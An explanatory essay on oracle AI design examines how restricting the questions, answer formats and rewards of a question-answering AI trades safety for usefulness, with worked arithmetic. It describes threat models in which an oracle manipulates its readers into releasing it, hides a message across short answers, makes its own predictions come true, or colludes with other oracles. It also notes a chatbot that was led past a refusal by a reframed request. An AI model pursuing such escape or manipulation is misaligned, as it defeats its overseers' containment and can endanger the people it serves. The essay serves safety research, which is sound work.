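# Restricting the Questions Put to an Oracle AI: What It Buys in Safety and Costs in Usefulness

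## What an oracle is, and when its questioner becomes the bottleneck

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012, *Thinking inside the box*). People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do next. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

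In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the oracle with two other types of system. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts in the world on its own, in pursuit of objectives that may lie far in the future. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises his view that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they could ultimately do. For example, an oracle's owners could get a machine by asking for its blueprint and building it themselves. This equivalence does not account for how long the building takes or who has to think of asking for the blueprint.

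Part of the oracle's appeal is that its goal looks easier to write down. In a mailing-list post, *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) sketched the goal of finding the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and printing it on ten pages. That is much simpler than specifying what humanity would want done with the world. He added that he had no settled opinion on whether an oracle was the best option. The simpler goal leaves everything apart from answering to people, so a very capable oracle may spend most of its time waiting for them.

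### Why answering questions is not harmless

People buy, build, prescribe and legislate based on the answers they get, so a system with its own aims could steer events by choosing what to answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which the oracle picks one output from a set. Most outputs end the episode after one question, one answer and one reward. At least one output, *e*, would eventually lead people to release the system from its confinement, which brings a higher reward than any other option. A system that maximises its reward will therefore pick *e*, whatever *e* contains.

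This argument assumes that such an output exists and that the system would gain something from release. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people. They assume the worst anyway and treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent, reasoning that a safeguard that works in the hardest case will also work in easier ones.

The other premise is more contested. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, disputes the idea that a system which only answers questions needs no goals. He argues that such a system needs powerful optimisation to work out which information to acquire, which problem-solving strategies to use and which of countless possible responses to give. This is convincing, but it does not establish that the optimisation is aimed at affecting the world as well as finding an answer, and Bostrom's chapter leaves room for an oracle that is not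 agent-like at all. Designers who cannot tell whether their oracle is agent-like must plan for the possibility that it is.

Harm can also come from an oracle with no hidden aims. In 2005 Bostrom took it as obvious that the right to ask would have to be limited, since an accurate answer to a terrorist's question would be a disaster. *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the 2014 book, lists "limited protection against foolish use" among the oracle's drawbacks. So there are two separate reasons to restrict the exchange, which are that the oracle may have hidden aims and that the person asking may be malicious or foolish.

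### Three kinds of restriction

Designers can restrict the subject of the questions, the form of the answers, or how the oracle earns its reward. All three restrictions determine the question set, which is the set of questions a design allows people to ask the oracle, but only the restriction on subject does so explicitly.

A restriction on subject limits the topics an oracle can be asked about, so it is easy to see what the designers have given up. For example, an oracle for mathematics takes no questions about politics, and an oracle with an approved list takes only the questions on that list.

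A restriction on form limits the oracle's output to a yes or no, a probability, or, in the low-bandwidth oracle, one entry from a short list fixed in advance. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice from 32 entries carries five, since 2⁵ = 32. Ten printed pages might hold a decent reply to the request "design a cheaper water filter", but a list of 32 entries cannot unless someone has already drawn up 32 designs. The question has then changed into "which of these is cheapest?" Armstrong and O'Rourke write, more generally, that the list of permissible answers partly defines the question.

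A team can recover some of this by asking a series of questions. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰ possibilities, slightly more than a million. But the team then has to work out how to sort the possibilities and write twenty questions instead of one. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that answers that are safe individually may be dangerous in combination, so they want the oracle to maximize only the reward for its next answer.

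Restricting how an oracle is rewarded also limits the questions it can be asked, though less obviously. The counterfactual oracle, for instance, earns a reward only on the rare occasions when no human reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing a reader. But its answers can be scored automatically only if a machine can record the relevant fact in time. This is possible for "What will this company's shares cost in three months?" but not for "Was the company right to close its factory?", so the second question is excluded even though no rule forbids the topic. Some designs let people score the answers, using their own judgment if necessary, which brings back many of the excluded questions but takes hours of human work.

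The restrictions also compound, so three mild ones can together leave few questions. If S is the set of questions on a permitted subject, F the set with a useful answer in the permitted form, and R the set that someone or something can score, then the question set is S ∩ F ∩ R.

### The work that stays with people

A hypothetical hospital has an oracle that can only choose from a list of answers. A nurse notices that patients on one ward recover more slowly than they should. This is problem finding, which means seeing that something is worth asking about before there is a question. Her colleagues then turn the worry into a question, "Which change to the ward's routine would most shorten the average stay over the next three months?" This is question formulation. Somebody lists a dozen possible changes, because the oracle cannot propose its own, and the oracle picks one. The staff then have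 to judge the pick, perhaps by trying it on one ward and comparing the results with another. Finally, somebody has to act on the answer by rewriting the rota, training the night shift and paying for the change.

An oracle leaves five tasks to people: finding the problem, formulating the question, listing candidate answers, judging and acting. Not every design requires all five in full. An oracle that answers in free text needs no list of candidates, and a counterfactual oracle has an automatic scorer for its unread answers, though people still have to decide how far to rely on the answers they read. The order can also vary. The hospital has to act on the new routine, on at least one ward, before it can judge it.

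The notes on Bostrom's book mention that one way to reduce the questioner's burden is to ask an untrustworthy oracle only questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. This policy is sensible, and it further restricts which questions can be asked.

### Which step binds

The simplest model treats the work as a production line. Each step can handle some number of questions a week, and the output of the whole line is the smallest of those numbers:

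$$\text{output} = \min(r_{\text{find}},\ r_{\text{formulate}},\ r_{\text{list}},\ r_{\text{answer}},\ r_{\text{judge}},\ r_{\text{act}})$$

The binding bottleneck is the step whose relaxation would raise the output of the whole process, while relaxing any other step would not.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each week a team can phrase 5 good questions, the oracle can answer 1,000, and the team can judge 2 answers. If the remaining steps keep pace, the output is 2 judged answers a week. Judging is the bottleneck, even though the oracle could answer far more questions than it receives. Three unjudged answers pile up every week, and phrasing questions faster would add to the backlog without increasing the output.

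| Case (illustrative) | Phrased per week | Oracle's capacity | Judged per week | Output | Binding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | Judging |
| Oracle 1,000 times faster | 5 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2 | Judging |
| Twice as many questions | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 | Judging |
| Judging capacity of 20 | 5 | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | Formulation |

The questioner becomes the bottleneck only in the last row, after somebody has made judging cheap.

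However, the same people often phrase the questions and judge the answers. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week, and that phrasing a question takes 4 hours and judging an answer takes 10. Phrasing five questions and judging two answers would take all 40 hours. If the team phrases only the questions whose answers it has time to judge, it can complete 40/14, or nearly 2.9, a week. Saving time on either task then raises output, so the bottleneck is the team's total time rather than either step. This is probably the more realistic picture of a small research group.

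The production line also assumes that many questions are in progress at once. When people follow a single question from start to finish, the times for each stage add up instead. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI agents in hardware design, works through this case with a standard formula. If one stage takes a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. With *f* at 0.2 and *s* at 20, the gain is a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast stage would give only 1.25. The paper presents these figures as illustrations, not measurements of real projects.

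Both calculations are strict, in that plenty of one step never makes up for a lack of another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that whether an input becomes a bottleneck depends on how complementary the inputs are. An oracle's long and careful answer may, for example, save the judge some work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the softer case. With human labour *L*, a share α of the research tasks open to AI, and unlimited computing power, research capacity still cannot exceed

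$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task substitutes for another. As σ approaches zero the limit becomes *L*/(1 − α), and with α at 0.2 that is again 1.25 times what people manage alone. With α at 0.9 it is 10 times, and if σ is 0.5 it is 100 times. So a human bottleneck need not mean a small gain. A great deal depends on how much of the work answering makes up, and for most fields nobody has a good figure.

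The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the human bottleneck in practice is judging outputs. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of verifying the result stays tied to human time, so verification ends up limiting growth. They point out that the first widely adopted AI products clustered where people can check an output in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Their result depends on how they assume the two costs change, and it concerns agents, which choose and carry out their own steps without a person phrasing a question at each one. An oracle needs people to ask questions as well as judge answers, so in a field where checking takes seconds, asking becomes the bottleneck.

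Acting on an oracle's answers can also be the bottleneck. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) asks researchers how plausible they find maximum speed-ups of about 100 times for cognitive tasks and about 25 times for physical ones, both taken from optimistic scenarios in the literature. If both figures held, a project that had been split equally between thinking and laboratory work would run 40 times faster. Laboratory work would then take up 80 per cent of the remaining time, so better answers would do little to speed the project up further.

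### The best question anyone thinks to ask

Some questions are more worth asking than others, so an oracle's usefulness is limited by which questions people think of. Counting its answers does not measure this limit. Suppose a team has five questions one week, and perfect answers to them would be worth 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 on some scale. Nobody has thought of a question whose answer would be worth 500. The best result that week is 10, and neither a faster oracle nor a hundred rewordings of the same five questions will raise it.

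Restrictions reduce usefulness here too. If the question worth 10 cannot be put as a choice from a list, the best result falls to 3, even though the number of answers per week may not change. A designer who measured only throughput would miss this loss. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an extreme case. It says that a system that safely reports whether a theorem has a proof in set theory might be within reach, but that it is unclear how to use such a system to save the world.

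Bostrom suggested in 2005 that a wise asker could ask the oracle itself how to proceed, and so get better questions than people would think of on their own. Yudkowsky objected to ideas of this sort that an oracle that already knows what people should ask hardly needs them to ask it. To advise people on what to ask, the oracle would already have to understand what they value, and its designers had hoped to avoid that problem by building a system that only answers questions.

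## Approved lists and "safe questions": two proposals of 2012

Bostrom's suggestion of asking the oracle what to ask works only if people can trust its advice. Two papers from 2012 instead give people rules for choosing the questions themselves. *Thinking inside the box* discusses the choice in a section headed "What shall we ask?" In *Leakproofing the singularity*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2012) proposes a stricter rule that permits only what he calls safe questions.

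### Choosing questions before the oracle exists

*Thinking inside the box* rules out long undirected conversations with an oracle. Each answer influences the next question, so an oracle with hidden aims could gradually lead people towards subjects they never meant to discuss. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, describe a related precaution of resetting the oracle after every question so that it cannot manipulate people over a long series of answers. The team must then supply the context again each time, which slows down even a well-planned series of questions.

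*Thinking inside the box* also separates predictions from problems. A prediction concerns what will happen, sometimes on the condition that people do something first, as in "How many accidents would there be if the city lowered its speed limit?" The oracle only works out the consequences of a measure people have already thought of. A problem calls for a way to reach a goal, as in "How can the city halve its accidents?" The oracle may then propose a measure nobody had considered, which helps people who are short of ideas but also gives a dishonest oracle more room to recommend something that serves its own ends. A cautious team could turn the problem into predictions by asking how many accidents to expect under each of twenty measures, but it would have to think of those measures itself.

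The paper's most restrictive suggestion is to publish all the questions before anyone starts designing the oracle, and to require a large majority, say nine-tenths, to approve them. Since the oracle does not exist at that stage, it cannot have influenced the list, and nobody controls it yet, so nobody can quietly ask it how to get rich or win power. Any group with more than a tenth of the votes can block a question, so only questions that hardly anyone fears will be approved. A question about how to redistribute farmland would probably fail even if most people wanted the answer.

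The paper recommends specific questions with answers that people can check and effects they can reverse. It contrasts asking for a better bulldozer with asking for a new world economy. Engineers can say beforehand how much earth the new bulldozer should move in an hour, test it alongside the old model, and scrap it if it disappoints. Nobody can test a new world economy alongside the old one, and undoing it after ten years would be a second upheaval. People also disagree about what would make an economy better, so they would argue about whether the oracle had answered the question.

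Checkable answers also take less time to judge, so a shortage of good questions is more likely to become the bottleneck. That shortage is hard to relieve if the list of questions was closed before the oracle existed.

### What a published list leaves out

A list fixed in advance cannot contain questions that arise from the oracle's answers. Suppose the oracle designs a bulldozer with a blade made of an unfamiliar alloy. The next questions would be why the alloy resists wear so well and whether it would also suit ploughs or drills, but nobody could have written these down before seeing the design.

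If each question has only a few possible answers, people can prepare a follow-up for each answer. Ten yes-or-no questions, each depending on the answers before it, would require a list of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 questions, of which the team would ask ten. With 32 possible answers to each question, even three rounds require 1 + 32 + 1,024 = 1,057. If the answer is ten pages of free text, nobody can prepare for every reply. A published list therefore works best with very short answers, and *Thinking inside the box* claims that people can split complex questions into yes-or-no ones.

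The list also goes out of date. A list closed in 2012 would contain no question about a virus that appeared in 2019. Voters could reopen it periodically to add new problems and follow-up questions, but if each vote took a year, an eight-step line of inquiry would take about eight years, however fast the oracle answered. Reopening the list also weakens its protection, because the oracle's earlier answers would then influence what people ask next.

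Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that restrictions of this kind make an oracle inefficient, but they consider the added safety worth the inefficiency. That is reasonable if the alternative is to leave the oracle switched off, since a few good answers are better than none. It is less convincing if other people are running systems without such rules, because the cautious owners then put up with the delay while the danger remains. "Inefficiency" also understates the loss, since people with a closed list never get answers to the questions that nobody thought of in time, even later.

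The vote offers some protection against malicious or foolish askers, but approving a question does not control who uses the answer. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example in which Claude Opus 5.5, a chatbot model, refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. It did describe such tactics to a user who claimed to expect them from a coworker and wanted to be prepared.

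In their main theorem, the attacker and the defender play a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both see the same advice, and the attacker can calculate at least as well as the defender, so if the advice lets her find her best strategy, he can find it too. He can then identify which of his own moves do best against it, and solve a set of linear equations to get his best strategy. Computer scientists believe this is an easier kind of calculation than finding that strategy from scratch. So any public advice that fully helps the defender in every such game also lets the attacker find his best strategy in every one.

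The theorem covers pure conflict, so it gives voters no reason to reject the bulldozer. On a question about defending computer networks, voters may have to choose between giving defenders less than full help and helping attackers as well. However, restricting an answer does not always make it less useful. Mattsson and colleagues also construct a game in which revealing part of the truth helps the defender as much as possible without helping the attacker, and revealing all of it does not achieve both.

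### Yampolskiy's safe question

Yampolskiy defines a safe question as one that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. When he explains why his example is safe, he also requires that the possible answers be equally likely and that the answer fit in a single bit, which makes it hard to hide a message in it. He suggests that a group of experts could review each question beforehand.

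In the example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and she thinks they are equally likely to work. She asks the oracle which to try first.

Suppose that exactly one of them works and that she can test only one at a time. If she picks at random, she has a cure after three years half the time and after six years the other half, so the average is 4.5 years. A correct pointer always gets her there in three, which saves 1.5 years on average. With *n* candidates, the one that works comes on average at position (*n* + 1)/2 in a random order, and the saving is

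$$\frac{3(n+1)}{2} - 3 = \frac{3(n-1)}{2}\ \text{years.}$$

| Candidates | Average wait, random order | Wait with a correct pointer | Saving | One-bit answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 years | 3 years | 1.5 years | 1 |
| 8 | 13.5 years | 3 years | 10.5 years | 3 |
| 32 | 49.5 years | 3 years | 46.5 years | 5 |

The longer lists need several questions of the form "Is the cure in this half?", each still with two equally likely answers. These savings apply to a single scientist working through the list. If 32 teams tested the 32 candidates at the same time, they would find the cure after three years anyway, and the oracle would save the work of 31 teams.

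Requiring equal odds reduces usefulness only slightly, because a single bit helps the scientist most when she has no idea which of two candidates to choose. If she already gave one a 90 per cent chance, she would try it first and wait 3.3 years on average, so a correct pointer would save her only 0.3 years.

Equal odds also limit the damage from a dishonest oracle. If it points to the wrong one of two cures, she waits six years instead of an average of 4.5, a loss of 1.5 years. The expected loss is the same with 32 candidates if she ignores the oracle after the first failure and tries the rest in random order. Yampolskiy compares the oracle to a very lucky guesser in a multiple-choice test, since people could have made the same choice by chance.

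This comparison holds for one question but weakens over a series. If one sequence of ten choices would lead to disaster, ten coin tosses would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing it, while a hostile oracle could choose it every time. Experts who review the questions one at a time could easily approve all ten.

In every row of the table, the cure was already among the scientist's candidates. If the only real cure is a compound she has never considered, the oracle cannot name it. Under this rule, the oracle can only help people find sooner the answers they could have reached without it.

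Whether an answer is "within reach" depends on how much time people allow themselves. Working through 32 candidates one by one could take 96 years, and working through a thousand could take 3,000. A human could answer such a question in principle, so it may pass Yampolskiy's test, but no research group would ever finish the work. By saving that time, the oracle would put the answer within reach. A review panel that sets no time limit therefore allows the oracle a much larger role than the two-cure example suggests, though it would still be choosing among candidates that people had listed.

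Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking inside the box*, uses a similar condition for a different purpose. If people ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time, they can check a random sample of the answers and estimate how far to trust the rest. Armstrong suggests checking about a thousand. They must choose the sample after the oracle has answered, since it might answer differently if it could tell which questions they would check.

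If all thousand answers are right, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the oracle's answers are wrong, however many it has given. This works well for errors that do limited damage, but an oracle that gives one harmful answer in 10,000 would still pass about nine times out of ten. If each answer takes a week to check, a thousand would also take one person about 20 years, and checking a thousand answers like the one about cancer would require a thousand drug trials.

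Yampolskiy makes modest claims for his protocol. In his later essay *The AI containment problem*, he thinks long-term, secure confinement is probably impossible and hopes only to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI. Giving up usefulness is more acceptable in a temporary protocol than in one people expect to use indefinitely.

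### Restricting the oracle to one field

A looser rule allows any question within a single field. Computer algebra systems, which manipulate mathematical formulas, already work roughly like this. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Sarma and Hay's suggestion that researchers study them as concrete examples of oracles. Users of these systems can ask new questions at any time, including ones suggested by earlier answers, so this rule avoids the main weakness of a published list. A narrow system can still be unsafe. Sarma and Hay warn that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in the design of such an oracle to manipulate its user.

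*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the search for medical treatments can continue without superintelligence and that narrowly focused AI can help speed it up. If so, people can get some of the benefits they want from an oracle without building a system capable of much else.

Designers can make a chemistry oracle by building a system that is only good at chemistry, or by taking a general system and refusing to pass on any other questions. The second option is widely available. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that essentially any artificial general intelligence (AGI) can be turned into an oracle by constraining how it interacts with the world. The two may look the same to a user, but they offer different protection. The filter stops a malicious person from asking about bank security,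 but the general system keeps its ability to work out who reads its answers and what would persuade them. The filter therefore does much less against an oracle with hidden aims.

*Thinking inside the box* points out that questions about economics or politics may require general ability. To forecast the effects of a new tax, for instance, an oracle may need to know how people work, vote, cheat and bring up children. This remark relies on the idea of AI-completeness, which Yampolskiy formalises in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. Roughly, a problem is AI-complete if every other problem that requires intelligence can be translated into it with fairly little computation, so that a system that solves it could also solve the others. He argues that the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, is AI-complete.

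If economics is AI-complete too, an oracle that answered economic questions well would have general ability, so the first way of restricting it would not be available and only the filter would keep it to its field. The paper raises this as a possibility, and it need not apply to every economic question. A fairly simple statistical model can forecast next quarter's inflation, with some error, without any data on voters.

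The same division exists within fields that look purely technical. An oracle that is good only at chemistry might rank ten compounds for a new malaria drug. Whether people in a particular district would finish the course of tablets depends on what they earn, whom they trust and how far they live from a clinic, so the oracle would need to know a great deal about people to answer that question.

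## The multiple-choice oracle: choosing from a fixed list

The low-bandwidth oracle can take questions on any subject, as long as people have prepared a list of candidate answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe the design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which is another title for the paper that discusses the dangerous output *e*. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this one is rewarded for answers that people read, so it could gain by influencing them. The list provides the protection, because the oracle, however intelligent, cannot give an answer that would lead people to release it if no such answer is on the list.

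### One question, one pick, one reward

Before asking, people draw up the list, *L*, and decide how and when they will score the entries. The oracle then names one entry, *o*, without explanation. People read it and act on it, but ask the oracle nothing else before the agreed date. They then score the pick and give the reward, which ends the episode.

In the simplest version, people rank all the entries at the end. If |*L*| is the number of entries and *r*(*o*) is the rank of the pick, with 1 for the best entry, the reward is

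$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

The oracle earns 1 for choosing the best entry and 0 for choosing the worst. In *Contest*, a forum post offering prizes for good questions, Armstrong (2019) gives the example of an oracle asked to pick, from a list of a thousand companies, the one whose value will rise most in percentage terms. With rewards spaced evenly by rank, a pick that came tenth would earn 990/999, or about 0.991. Even this simple question needs a clearer time period, because Armstrong asks about the rise over a week but ranks the companies at the end of the month.

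The ranking only works as a reward if reading the answer does not change which entry is best. Suppose investors put so much money into whichever company the oracle names that it always comes first. All thousand answers would then earn 1, and the reward would no longer favor the company that would have done best anyway. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a broader form of this danger, in which an oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing chooses words that make its prediction come true. A fixed list removes that freedom, but the oracle can still choose which prediction to make true. In Armstrong's example the programmer invests discreetly, which reduces the problem.

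The condition requires only that the same entry rank first whichever answer people read. Any other pick then ranks second at best and earns at most (|*L*| − 2)/(|*L*| − 1), so the oracle always does best by naming the top entry, even if its answer changes the order of the others.

The oracle must also care only about the current episode, or it could give a worse answer now to get easier questions later. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post announcing the work, asked whether this assumes that the AI will behave well. Armstrong replied that designers give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can limit the reward to one episode and train the oracle in the same way.

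This reply describes what the designers reward, but a trained system may pursue something else. In the discussion under *Contest*, one participant noted that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks through many small adjustments, does not distinguish a system that cares about one episode from one that cares about many. The two systems can behave identically throughout training.

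Another reader of *Oracle paper* raised a problem that would remain even if the training worked. An oracle might treat its own answer as evidence of what similar oracles had already done. If it is inclined to give a dangerous answer, others probably gave one too, and one of those oracles may already be free and about to release this one before the episode ends. A short list is a good defence because the oracle cannot act on this reasoning unless the list includes a dangerous answer.

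### Questions people can only judge afterwards

Companies are easy to rank because their share prices are public. For many questions, people cannot say in advance what would make an answer good, but they expect to recognize a good one when they see it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give research funding as their example, and in *Contest* Armstrong imagines choosing among a million AI safety projects.

Ranking fails here because people would have to fund every project to rank them all, which would cost £100 billion at £100,000 each. If they funded only the oracle's pick, it would rank first whichever project it was, because the other 999,999 would never have started.

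The solution is to compare the oracle's pick with one other project. The oracle names project A, and people draw project B at random from the others. They fund both for a year and then judge which did better. The oracle gets a reward of 1 if A did better and 0 if B did.

On average, this gives the same reward as the full ranking. A project of rank *r* would beat |*L*| − *r* of the |*L*| − 1 others, so its chance of beating one drawn at random is (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1), which is the formula for *R*(*o*). An oracle that maximises its expected reward will therefore name the best project, even though people fund only two projects.

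The oracle can still have an incentive to name the best project when the judges make mistakes. If they choose the wrong project 30 per cent of the time, whichever projects they are comparing, the oracle's chance of winning ranges from 0.3 if it names the worst project to 0.7 if it names the best. Errors that the oracle can predict are more harmful. If the judges favour famous laboratories, the oracle will earn more by naming a famous laboratory's project than a slightly better one from an unknown team. One entrant in the contest also warned that people who know which experiment the oracle picked may run it differently. A computer could avoid this by making the random draw and passing on both names in random order, so that neither the teams nor the judges know which one the oracle picked.

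The comparison makes the question easier to formulate, because nobody has to define good research beforehand. But judging the answer takes more work, since people have to follow two projects for a year. Half the money also goes to a project chosen by lot. The comparison reveals little about the oracle, because one that picked at random would win half the time and would win five in a row once in 32 attempts. If the comparisons run one after another, even that weak evidence takes five years to collect.

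### Splitting a question into small answers

*Thinking inside the box* claims that people can split complex questions into yes-or-no ones. If so, limiting an oracle to short answers does not limit what people can ask it. Arithmetic supports the claim, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one project out of a million. People can do this without understanding the subject, by numbering the projects in binary and asking, one at a time, for the digits of the best project's number.

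The same method works for free text. Five yes-or-no answers can identify any of 27 characters (26 letters and a space), so ten pages of 3,000 characters each would take 150,000 questions. But people would then be reading ten pages of the oracle's own text, so limiting each answer would not have protected them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke show how this can go wrong on a much smaller scale. Suppose people consider five bits per answer safe, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so identifying one takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. If they can check the first half on its own, they run the first oracle, reward it, shut it down, and only then run the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message, and both gain when people read it and release them. Armstrong and O'Rourke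 conclude that the best questions for this design break down into small parts, each of which people can verify before asking for the next.

Whether this is possible depends on the problem. Suppose an aircraft has a fault in one of 1,024 parts, arranged in 32 units of 32 parts. An oracle names a unit, and mechanics replace it with a spare to see whether the fault disappears. If it does, they ask the oracle which part of the unit is broken. A safe with two dials of 32 positions each also has 1,024 possible answers, but its door stays shut until both dials are right, so nobody can check one dial alone. People could still ask the oracle for the position of one dial, which is five bits, and find the other five bits themselves by trying all 32 settings of the other dial.

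The binary digits of a project's number fail the same test as the dials, because people have no way to check an oracle's report that the number begins with a 1. This rules out the split that takes no thought, so somebody has to find one that follows the structure of the problem. The mechanics could use such a split because an engineer had already divided the aircraft into units and they had spares to test with.

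Some problems have parts that affect each other. Suppose engineers are choosing from 32 engines and 32 blades for a new bulldozer. They could ask the oracle for the best engine, test it with the old blade, and then ask for the best blade. But the best combination might be a powerful engine and a heavy blade, and that engine might do badly with the old, light blade. The engineers would then reject the right answer. To avoid this, they have to know in advance that the choice of engine and the choice of blade depend on each other.

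Even the first step is difficult with a disease that nobody understands. Doctors could ask whether the cause is an infection, then whether it is inherited, and so on through every type of cause they know. If the real cause is of a type they have never considered, every honest answer will be no. Ruling out those causes is useful, but the doctors still won't know what to ask next.

Checking every part also takes time. Choosing among a million options takes four rounds with five bits per answer, since 32⁴ is 1,048,576, and twenty rounds with one bit. If each check takes a month, the stricter limit increases the checking time from four months to twenty. The 2012 claim is right about how much information people can get through short answers, but it leaves out the work of splitting the question and checking the parts.

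### What a longer list buys

One way to estimate how good the best entry on a list will be is to assume that the candidates' values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that each is independent of the others. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the average value of the best of *n* candidates, measured in standard deviations above the mean:

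$$E_n \approx \left(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\right)^4$$

It holds for *n* from 2 to 100 million. The table applies it to an ordinary list, whose candidates average 40 points with a standard deviation of 10, and to a better-written list, whose candidates average 50 with the same standard deviation.

| Entries | Bits | Best entry, in standard deviations above the mean | Best score, ordinary list | Best score, better-written list |
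|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 | 2.07 | 60.7 | 70.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 72.4 | 82.4 |
| 50,000 | 15.6 | 4.24 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.87 | 88.7 | 98.7 |

Lengthening the list from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the best score by 16 points. Writing better candidates raises it by 10 points while keeping the list at 1,000, a gain that would otherwise require a list about 50 times as long.

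*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page comparing methods for this calculation, gives an upper bound of √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations. Since ln *n* is proportional to the number of bits, doubling this bound takes four times as many bits. The bound is loose for short lists, and the real figures in the table grow slightly faster, from 2.07 at five bits to 4.87 at about twenty. Still, each extra bit adds less usefulness than the one before, while doubling the number of possible messages. This is a reason to keep lists short and put the effort into what goes on them.

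Variety matters as well as average quality. If scores on the ordinary list had a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10, the best of 1,000 candidates would score 88.6, practically the same as the best of a million in the table. If the more unusual ideas also lowered the average from 40 to 35, the best would still score 83.6. The people writing the list can therefore include many bad ideas to get a few very good ones, provided the oracle picks honestly.

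A dishonest oracle could pick the worst entry instead. With 1,000 candidates and the original spread, that entry scores about 7.6 on average, and a more varied list would contain worse ones. If the candidates are research grants, a bad pick wastes one grant. If they are laws or military plans, somebody should remove the dangerous entries first, and that work also grows with the length of the list.

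These figures assume that value follows a bell curve. If a few ideas are worth far more than all the others, a longer list helps more. For example, if the logarithm of value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 1,000 candidates is typically worth about 26 times the middle one, and the best of a million about 130 times. The figures also assume that the later candidates are as good and as varied as the first thousand. People who have written 1,000 ideas will probably repeat themselves long before they reach a million, which would make the table's figures for the longer lists too high.

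Poor judging reduces the benefit of a list of any length. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* notes that when two measures are imperfectly correlated, the candidate that ranks first on one rarely ranks first on the other, especially in a large group. An oracle rewarded by human judges will pick the entry it expects them to score highest. If those expected scores correlate at 0.5 with the candidates' real worth, its pick will be only half as many standard deviations above the mean in real worth as in expected score. Choosing from a million candidates would then gain 2.43 standard deviations, slightly less than the 2.5 that perfect judges would get from a list of 100. A team with such judges would gain more by improving its judging than by writing more candidates.

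### Lists that nobody has to write

Some lists can be made without people thinking of the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's general method is to let *L* contain every message shorter than some length *K*. With 26 letters and ten digits, there are 47,989 messages of fewer than four characters, including the empty one. That is enough for an airport code or any number up to 999. The list includes the right answer even if nobody suspected it, as long as it fits into three characters.

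"Bug Finder", an entry in the 2019 contest, uses a list that suits its subject better. The list pairs every location in a program with every type of bug, such as a buffer overflow, in which the program writes past the end of the memory reserved for its data. The types also include "other", for anything that people forgot. With 100,000 lines and ten types of bug, the list has a million pairs, which a computer can produce almost instantly. The oracle names one pair, experts search that line for that type of bug, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a bug they find.

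This list covers every bug that sits on a single line. A line number is a less exact description of other faults, such as a mismatch between two distant parts of a program or a check the programmer forgot to write, but it may still lead the experts close enough to find them.

The bell curve describes this list poorly because almost every pair is worthless. Suppose 50 of the million pairs contain a real bug. The most serious, at rank 1, gets a rank reward of 1, and the most trivial, at rank 50, gets 0.99995. A perfect maximiser would still choose the most serious bug, but a real system would have almost no incentive to look for it. Comparing its choice with a random rival would not help either, since the rival would nearly always be a line with nothing wrong. The contest entry avoids this by basing the reward on the seriousness of the bug, so the experts have to assign a value to what they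 find instead of just comparing two candidates.

Computer-generated lists can also become too long to be safe. Another entry would have the oracle choose which neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster, in any combination. With 300 neighbourhoods there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so one answer carries 300 bits, as much as a 60-character message at five bits per character. For "Bug Finder", a commenter suggested first narrowing the search with existing fault-locating software, so that the oracle would need fewer bits on average.

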